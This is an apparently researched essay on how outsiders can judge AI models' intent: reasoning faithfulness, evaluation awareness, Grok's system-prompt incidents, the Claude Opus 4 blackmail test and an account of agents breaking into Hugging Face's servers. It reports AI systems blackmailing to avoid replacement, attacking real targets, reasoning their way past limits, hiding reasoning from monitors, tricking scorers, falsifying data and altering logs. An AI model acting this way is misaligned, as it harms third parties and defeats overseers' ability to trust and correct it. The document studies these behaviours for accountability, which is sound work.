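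Those models are now old, and the test was unfair in one respect, because following a hint takes almost no thought and a model doesn't need to write anything about it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 more recent models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps proved necessary. Models trained specifically to reason by trial and error did better. But these tasks also required little thought. They were school-level maths and judging whether a text was positive or negative, which the models can largely do without writing out their reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that plans an attack over hundreds of steps.

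No single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness. Giving a model a hint can expose reasoning that it constructs to justify an answer it has already reached. Deleting parts of the reasoning can show that the answer did not depend on the written steps, and paraphrasing it can show whether the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from all of these tests, and found that no leading developer does. Without access to the raw text, outsiders cannot reproduce the results that developers do publish.

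OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra cover a wider range of tasks. Astra does a task, and a second model, called a monitor, has to determine, for example, whether a hint influenced Astra or whether Astra cheated. The monitor sees Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor's score depends on how many real cases it catches and how many innocent cases it clears, so it cannot score well by flagging everything.

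Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's in most comparisons, and OpenAI describes the decrease as "substantial". Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote at length.

In some tests, the written reasoning left the model's intent unclear. In one set of health questions, extra information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that didn't appear to depend on that information. Anthropic found the same pattern in much weaker models in 2025. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the information more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning is not always the most revealing part of a transcript.

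The models also described similar conduct in different words. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Sol tended to write that its workaround bypassed a constraint, while Astra often presented its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment, but two models could cheat in the same way and leave very different evidence of intent.

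Astra is also better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. This does not show that Astra shapes its reasoning without being asked. Google DeepMind reports no such increase in control for Gemini 4 Argon over an earlier Gemini model after accounting for length.

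### Why an admission counts for more than silence

If a model writes that an action is forbidden and then takes it, the reasoning is strong evidence that the model had represented the rule. A confused model would be unlikely to write this. The experiments on unfaithfulness do not weaken this inference much, because they mostly show models leaving out real influences on their answers and rarely show them inventing a forbidden aim.

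An outsider can use the 2025 hint experiment to estimate how much more informative an admission is than silence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer. Suppose the model would also wrongly credit the hint in 1% of other cases (an invented figure), and that the outsider initially thinks influence is 50% likely. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 and raises the probability of influence to 96%. Silence has a ratio of 0.75 / 0.99, or about 0.76, and lowers the probability only to 43%.

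However, an admission is better evidence of what a model knew than of what it intended, and models often write down possibilities that they later reject. In another rerun of the AISI incident, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh "the risk of harming real people". After investigating further, it concluded that the project's maintainer was simulated and went ahead. A critic could quote the first remark to suggest that Opus 5 knowingly attacked a real person. The full reasoning supports a narrower claim, that Opus 5 recognised the risk and then convinced itself that the risk was not real.

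Reasoning that doesn't mention harm is harder to interpret, because the model may have considered the harm without writing about it or never considered it. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the incident with several models, the reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. They take the runs that didn't mention it as a sign of possible carelessness, which would be a serious fault but different from knowingly doing harm.

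The best argument for giving some weight to reasoning that shows no sign of harmful intent is that models need to write in order to do hard things. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. An attack that takes hours of planning should therefore leave traces, and a complete raw transcript without any would be meaningful evidence that the model didn't plan one, though a short excerpt would not be.

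This argument is getting weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI report that many properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes.

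Reasoning that excuses an action deserves more suspicion than an admission or silence. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Even an authentic quotation in which Mythos 5 says its target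 is simulated may therefore be poor evidence of an honest mistake.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable if one model's reasoning reveals less than another's. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and judged misalignment from the models' reasoning. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Some of that improvement could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. But Astra also did better on tests that depend on actions. For example, Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

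### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can distort evidence about the model's intent. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is checking will look safer than it is, while one that attacks a company because it thinks the company is fake may look more dangerous.

In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Mythos 5.2 may not have believed it was being evaluated each time it considered the possibility, and the 96% figure does not show how often the thought changed what the model did.

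In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

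When models suspect they are being tested, it is difficult to tell whether newer ones have better intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The investigators cannot say how much of the decrease comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

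Astra presents the opposite difficulty. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks broke the limits of the task but did not show that it would knowingly harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because in July Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when it was real.

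One possible remedy is to exclude runs in which a model expresses suspicion that it is being tested. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction before the exclusion. But this method only catches suspicion that the models wrote down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports that studies of Mythos's internal activity found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning. Apollo found written suspicion in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

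### Asking a model why it acted

People often ask a model why it did something, as many users did during Grok's "white genocide" episode in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

Grok's explanations contradicted one another. It told some users that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. After xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, Grok told a user that a rogue employee had tampered with its instructions.

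Two of these answers resemble xAI's account, but that does not mean Grok remembered its reasons. A model asked about its past conduct writes a new answer based on the text available to it. It often cannot see its earlier reasoning, and the text contains no record of the internal activity behind its earlier reply. If the altered prompt was still in place, Grok could have read it and repeated its contents. Grok could also have repeated xAI's statement once it was public, or made up a plausible explanation, as any reader of the conversation could. A user cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

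AISI's experiments on Mythos 5 show how far a model's answers can differ from its behaviour. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The investigators edited this summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its tool calls, or asked it about the situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run in which it was left to continue, though anyone who saw only its answers would have expected it to stop.

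Asking a model about a run afterwards can also prompt ideas that it did not have at the time. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning suggested that it might be in an alignment test. When the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of answers. This shows that it could often work out the purpose when asked, but it is not good evidence that it had been thinking about the purpose during the runs.

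Follow-up questions can still help investigators, but they need to check the answers against other records. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper that introduced most of the tests later used on Astra, reports that monitors did better when they could also read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, however, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked about its work afterwards, it sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them.

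## Published system prompts

When a developer blames an instruction for its model's behaviour, outsiders can check that explanation by reading the instruction, if they have access to it. A system prompt is ordinary text, so reading it takes no special equipment or training. Elon Musk's company xAI has blamed Grok's prompt for three episodes of misbehaviour, and it began publishing the prompt after the second.

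### Grok in February and May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of the questions, such as one about a wrestling match and one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC reproduced it. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

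Outsiders suspected that the system prompt had been edited before xAI commented. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who had noted that editing the prompt is how you would change a chatbot's output very quickly and without regard for side effects. Late on 15 May, xAI confirmed that an unauthorised change had been made to the prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", but did not name the person who made it or release its text.

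xAI had given a similar explanation in February. Users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, told users that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company reversed it once people complained.

The two explanations are similar, but outsiders had much better evidence for the first. In February, they saw the instruction before xAI said anything about it. In May, they had xAI's statement and a supposed copy of the altered prompt. Grok had produced that copy for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci and could have made it up.

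xAI responded to the May episode by promising stricter reviews of prompt changes, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a history of each change. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found that the published versions were mostly technical, with no sign of political influence. We would expect this if xAI had already removed the offending line, but also if there had never been one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the published prompts did nothing to confirm xAI's account of May.

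### Grok in July 2025

The repository was more useful two months later. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that the company added lines to the public prompt over that weekend, including instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

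Musk first blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some posts contained Nazi references nobody had asked for, so manipulation by users cannot be the whole explanation.

xAI's full account came late on 11 July. The company wrote that an update to code "upstream" of Grok had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. It had run experiments to find the lines responsible, and it blamed three of them. In one, Grok was described as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo whatever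 hate speech was already in a thread.

| Pacific time | Event | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt | Repository |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | An update brings back the old instructions | xAI's statement only |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic replies | Public posts |
| 8 July, about 3 PM | xAI disables the chatbot, 16 hours after the update | xAI's statement, and the pause in replies |
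| Night of 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | Repository |
| 11 July | xAI blames the three old lines | xAI's statement |

If xAI's account is true, anyone who relied on the repository would have blamed the wrong text. The programmer Simon Willison's best guess at first was that the cause was the public lines about biased media and political incorrectness, which had appeared just before the incident. After xAI's statement, he looked for the line about not being afraid to offend people and found that it had never been in the published history.

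The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, but saved posts with reliable timestamps could test xAI's account. xAI added the public line about 31 hours before the update that it blames. If the public line was enough to cause the behaviour, Grok should have posted similar things during those 31 hours. If the old instructions were necessary, such posts should begin only after 11 PM on 7 July. A few bad posts during those 31 hours would not prove much unless they were more common than before 6 July.

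xAI paused the chatbot, removed the line from the published prompt, deleted the old code and reorganised the system within a few days, so outsiders cannot tell which of these steps stopped the behaviour.

### What developers publish in 2026

xAI's repository of Grok prompts is no longer a reliable guide to what Grok receives. A listing of the company's repositories from autumn 2025 shows that the prompts were last updated on 2 September. As of September 2026, the company, by then calling itself SpaceXAI, had last updated them on 18 November 2025, although it had updated several of its other repositories in August and September 2026.

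An online collection of chatbot prompts called elifuzz includes one for Grok 4.2, dated 17 February 2026, in which Grok leads a team of other agents. If that text is genuine, xAI has deployed at least one prompt without adding it to its prompt repository, so an old date there does not necessarily mean that the prompt is unchanged.

Anthropic has published prompts for longer, starting in August 2024 with versions dated 12 July. Willison (2024) recorded this at the time in *Anthropic Release Notes*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with "industry-leading transparency" for this. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which Claude receives in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic's prompt updates also don't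 apply to the API, which programmers use to access the model directly.

Most other developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency about the prompts of frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

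Coding tools are more open, because some companies release the whole program. OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe both come with readable instructions. xAI released the code of Grok Build in July 2026, after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers. The release included the main prompt, but Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, noted that it arrived as a single commit (one recorded change) with no earlier history. Outsiders therefore can't read the instructions the tool had when it was uploading people's files.

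### Three tests of a published prompt

Outsiders can check whether a published prompt contains an instruction for the behaviour, and whether its version history shows that the instruction was in place when the behaviour occurred. They can also run the same model without the instruction to see whether the behaviour stops.

Anyone can read a published system prompt, and doing so can quickly correct a wrong guess about why a model behaves as it does. In August 2026, Willison quoted a passage about US export controls from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models, and the passage instructs Claude to confirm the suspension matter-of-factly and to give a fair account without personal opinions. Without seeing this instruction, a user who noticed Claude's careful neutrality on the subject might have attributed it to training.

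A published prompt can also show that a model was told not to do what it did. For example, OpenAI added a line to Codex's prompt to suppress talk of goblins. If Codex mentioned goblins anyway, it was not following an instruction in that prompt.

Published prompts are harder to check against an incident when an instruction permits or encourages something without asking for it. If xAI's account is right, the May instruction called for a particular political answer. The three lines that xAI blamed in July were instructions to be blunt, be engaging and match the tone of other people's posts. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitism had to come from somewhere else. xAI says it came from the threads, but that explanation is less convincing for the unprompted posts.

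The second check is to compare the dates of prompt changes with the dates of the behaviour. In mid-July 2025 the new Grok 4 had two other faults. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and adopted the name. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. xAI announced that it had adjusted the prompts, and Willison found matching changes in the repository, including a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". The match confirms that xAI made the repair it described, but not that xAI was right about the cause.

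Whoever creates a version history can choose its dates. Willison, for example, had Claude Code turn Anthropic's page of prompts into a GitHub history with what he called "fake" commit dates, so that readers could browse the changes in order. A copy that an outsider saved at the time is therefore better evidence than a date that a developer entered later.

### Removing one line from Grok's prompt

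The third check is an experiment, and the "politically incorrect" line is a good candidate for it because the repository has versions of the prompt both with and without the line. An outsider could proceed as follows:

1. Take the public prompt that was in force on 8 July 2025 and make a copy without the line. Make a third version that also lacks the line but includes the three lines that xAI blamed.
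2. Collect posts that drew antisemitic replies from Grok, with the threads they belonged to, since xAI says that Grok was echoing the threads. Add some ordinary posts for comparison.
3. Send every post many times, with each version of the prompt, to the same model through the API. Willison identifies the model as Grok 3, so a test on Grok 4 would not do.
4. Have people who don't know which prompt produced which reply count the antisemitic ones.

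| Public prompt with the line | Without the line | Without it, plus xAI's three lines | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Rare | Rare | The public line was enough to cause the behaviour, and xAI's explanation is doubtful |
| Rare | Rare | Common | xAI's explanation is probably right |
| Common | Rare | Common | Either set of lines could have caused it, so the timing of the posts matters |
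| Common | Common | Common | The cause lies in the rest of the prompt, the threads or the model's training |
| Rare | Rare | Rare | The experiment has not recreated the conditions of 8 July |

If the behaviour is common in all three versions, the natural next step is to remove the prompt. Antisemitic replies to ordinary posts would then point strongly towards training as the cause.

The last row is the easiest to misread, because a company could present it as proof that its prompt was harmless when the outsider may only have run too few trials. Suppose a prompt produces an antisemitic reply 2% of the time (an invented figure). The chance of seeing no such reply in 100 trials is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and 150 trials would bring that below 5%. A 2% rate would be disastrous on a network where a chatbot answers huge numbers of posts.

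The API may also add text to the prompt. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI's repository included prompts the company inserts before the user's text when programmers use Grok through the API. OpenAI also inserts text but does not publish it. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, though he had not supplied the date. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. An outsider who removes their own instructions may therefore still be testing the model with the developer's instructions in place.

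xAI describes its own July experiments as "ablations", the usual term for removing parts of a system to see what changes. Its statement named the guilty lines but gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without them. It was also careless about wording. At one point it quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that does not appear in any of the three lines as xAI had just listed them.

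After the February episode, xAI unintentionally ran a cruder version of the removal test when it removed the instruction that had stopped Grok from naming Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. If the instruction had been the only cause, the old answers should have come back. The Decoder reports that they did not in tests in April, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control outside the prompt. Different search results could also have changed the answers, since Grok runs searches before it replies. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for transparency about such controls.

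### What the published text leaves out

Outsiders can't tell from a repository whether the published text is the text the model received. xAI copied its prompts there by hand, and Willison argued after the July episode that the repository should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. Automatic updates would keep the company from forgetting to publish a change, but they might not have caught the July problem, because by xAI's account the old instructions entered through a different part of the code. Outsiders would need a record of the model's complete input, which only the developer has.

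A model's full input contains much more than the system prompt. On X, it includes the thread that Grok is replying to and anything it finds by searching. Willison reported in 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools, which are also instructions because they explain when and how to use each tool. The prompt also doesn't include filters that block or alter a reply after the model has written it. After the July posts, xAI announced measures to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but The Decoder noted that the company did not specify what they were. A filter like that could stop the visible behaviour without changing the model.

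Even an accurate published prompt may not be the one that was in use during an incident. A developer that publishes its prompt afterward publishes the repaired version, as xAI did in May. Developers also rarely publish the prompts for internal test runs, and OpenAI left the prompt out of its report on the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders have therefore been unable to apply even the first check to the most serious incidents of 2026.

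### Prompts that users extract

Users can often get a prompt without the developer's help by asking the model to repeat its instructions. The February instruction came to light this way. Babuschkin said at the time that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. But the prompt contained an instruction not to display it. According to The Decoder (2025), Babuschkin said this was a precaution against the model including the prompt in replies by accident.

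An extracted prompt is useful because the developer did not choose to release it. If it matches the published version, the published version is probably accurate for that product on that day. Any extra line in the extracted prompt is a discrepancy the developer should explain. Collections such as *System Prompts Leaks* hold prompts for many products from several companies, so outsiders can compare versions even when the developer publishes nothing.

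A model asked for its system prompt can invent a plausible one. Asking repeatedly helps, since an invented text is likely to vary. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several different ways, got the same text every time and concluded that it was probably real. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so he was able to intercept its prompt. An intercepted prompt is better evidence than any answer from the model, but outsiders can't intercept the prompt of a chatbot that runs entirely on the developer's servers.

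Publishing a system prompt can make extraction less reliable, because a model may copy the published prompt instead of revealing its own. If it could have done so, a match between the two is weak evidence that the published prompt is accurate. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version that spends longer on each question, found that it would not show its prompt. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then considered that the website might be failing to display part of the text. When another user did obtain a prompt, Willison pointed out that Grok might have searched the web and found the published prompt of the ordinary version.

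Extraction also has to happen while the behaviour is going on, because a user who asks a day later gets the repaired prompt, just as a reader of the repository does. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes looking for signs of an ideological change in the model's answers when nobody obtained the text in time. The paper describes a test using Grok 4's published prompt and a second version written to be biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. The method still appeared to work on a prompt of that length and complexity, though the test covered only one such pair. A method like this can show that something changed without showing what, and further training could shift a model's answers too.

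### Instructions and dispositions

If an outsider got past these obstacles and showed that Grok's antisemitic replies stop when one line is removed, this would support the claim that the instruction played a part, but it would not show that the model was otherwise sound. In a July 2025 comment that Willison quoted, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's approach to safety must have been looser even if the change triggered the behaviour. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* also doubted that the deleted "politically incorrect" line was the decisive cause.

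Bicking did not offer a controlled comparison, but later experiments support his reasoning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that tended to adopt Hitler's persona as a result of their training. With no system prompt, they identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. An instruction to be funny when role-playing raised the figure to 69%, while an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing lowered it to zero.

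The models' tendency towards this behaviour came from training, not from the instruction to be funny, which has nothing to do with Hitler. But someone who ran the removal test on that instruction would find that it more than doubled the behaviour, and might blame a badly worded prompt. Someone who saw only the version with no such replies might conclude that the model was safe. The researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, so the figures show that this can happen, not how often it does in commercial products.

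A published prompt is good evidence of whether a model was told to do something, but weak evidence about its disposition. To learn about that, outsiders would have to run the model with many different prompts, and with none, and see which behavior persists.

The prompt is much better evidence about the developer than about the model. In January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* checked the public rules and found a ban on helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material. The same rules included an instruction to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. That wording has since reached a British court. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), lawyers for the politician,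 Asato, allege that the prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", and they have made it central to their claim. Their case is about what xAI allowed, so they do not need to show what Grok intended.

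## System cards and developers' own incident reports

A published prompt shows what a developer told its model to do, but outsiders mostly depend on the developer's system cards and incident reports to learn what the model then did. Researchers elicited some of the misbehaviour described in these documents with tests designed for that purpose. The rest occurred unplanned while a model was doing another task. Outsiders can repeat a test if the developer publishes it, but they often can't recreate an unplanned event because the setting it happened in no longer exists.

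### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The emails it could read implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not.

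Anthropic explained in the card that it had built the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given other options, Claude strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. A careful reader could therefore have rejected the idea that Claude habitually resorted to blackmail. But the card only summarised the emails and the prompt, so the reader could not have tested whether some detail of the scenario caused the blackmail.

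In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, together with its code. Lynch and colleagues' 2026 study is a sequel to it. The researchers ran a new version of the scenario on models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Such high rates in models from five companies made it unlikely that a quirk of Claude's training explained the behavior. The researchers also found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's was enough to make some models misbehave. Without either, the models generally behaved well.

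With the code, an outsider could run the scenario on any model available through an API, including Claude Opus 4 itself, and change one line at a time. The instruction about goals was an obvious line to try changing. In the experiment on Claude Opus 4.1 described earlier, removing a similar instruction prevented most but not all of the blackmail.

Critics called the scenarios contrived because the affair, the replacement and the deadline all appeared within a few emails, and argued that a model trained on many thrillers might simply continue the plot. The researchers conceded part of this, writing that putting the important facts so close together might have made blackmail unusually salient, and that they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

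There was also some evidence that the models were not just playing a part. When Claude Opus 4 was told to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. A model that was playing a part should have used blackmail more often when it thought it was being tested. The comparison is imperfect because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and what a model writes about its situation can depend on what it is about to do, as the Mythos 5 incident later showed.

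The researchers also replied more broadly that a stress test should show what a model does when it has no good options left, before that happens in real work. The events of 2026 partly support them, since models did attack real organisations when they could not solve their tasks legitimately. But Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task, and self-preservation, the motive that made the blackmail test famous, played no part in them.

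### Unplanned misbehaviour in system cards

System cards also describe things models did in ordinary testing or internal use. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

METR collects such cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Of its 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards: 13 from the Mythos Preview card, seven from the Opus 4.7 card and one from the Opus 4.6 card. Another 18 come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

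METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 helps grade the incidents, including its own seven. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

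That last result is only partly reassuring, because an agent that had erased its logs would be less likely to end up on the list. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR also warns that public descriptions often contain little information, which makes incidents harder to grade and interpret. This is a particular problem for claims about intent. METR publishes transcripts from its own tests, so readers can check its scores against them. For an incident from a system card, readers may have only the developer's short description, and its wording may determine how they judge the model's intent. For example, "searched for credentials" could describe a model that knew the credentials were off limits or one that thought it could use whatever it found.

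The list is also a poor guide to which company's models behave worst. It drew seven times as many incidents from Anthropic's system cards as from OpenAI's blog post, but the difference reflects how much each company had published as well as how its models behaved. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had 19 cases on a page of its own.

A system card can also miss a serious problem that exists when the developer writes it. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model showed when it published its malicious package. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. Yet the incident happened during a kind of evaluation that Anthropic regularly runs before release, and nobody at the company noticed it until July, so the people writing the card may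 have had the evidence in their own files.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, along with a shorter summary. According to OpenAI, agents in separate training runs had been using an internal store of software packages as a shared message board since May. A repair in early July wiped the board. Agents taking a security test then rebuilt it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

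The summary includes more than a dozen short excerpts from the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that its attack on a third party with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal was still a solution. Another wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

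Simple confusion does not explain these excerpts well. Some agents had noted the limit before they crossed it, and the refusals show that agents could comply with it. But OpenAI chose the excerpts, and they cannot show how many agents had doubts or how many stopped. Counting them requires the transcripts, about 1,300 of which OpenAI gave to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two organisations published their own analysis the same day.

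A careful reader could also reach a different conclusion about the agents' motive from the one OpenAI emphasises. OpenAI describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. But it also explains that most of the agents already had the correct answer, because they had found a way to generate it without solving the task. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

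Forlini reported that METR and Redwood thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but suggest different intents. An agent that looks up an answer is cheating, but one that breaks into a company to learn how to fool the scorer is also planning a deception.

OpenAI's statements about concealment are harder to check. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes OpenAI's finding that some models had deleted or altered records of their actions. OpenAI wrote that agents that broke into its systems had targeted the automated systems evaluating them, and that there was "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked whether this meant that agents had made some attempts to fool humans,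 and readers cannot find out without the logs.

The technical report also omitted code, the agents' actual messages and the prompt. OpenAI staff had shown some of those messages at a conference three weeks earlier, and the summary quotes several. The report used a hypothetical example to show how an agent could hide a message in a web address. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks before OpenAI's, included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

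Some of OpenAI's most important claims are about what would have happened under other conditions. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness. It also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is about the system OpenAI had in late August, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

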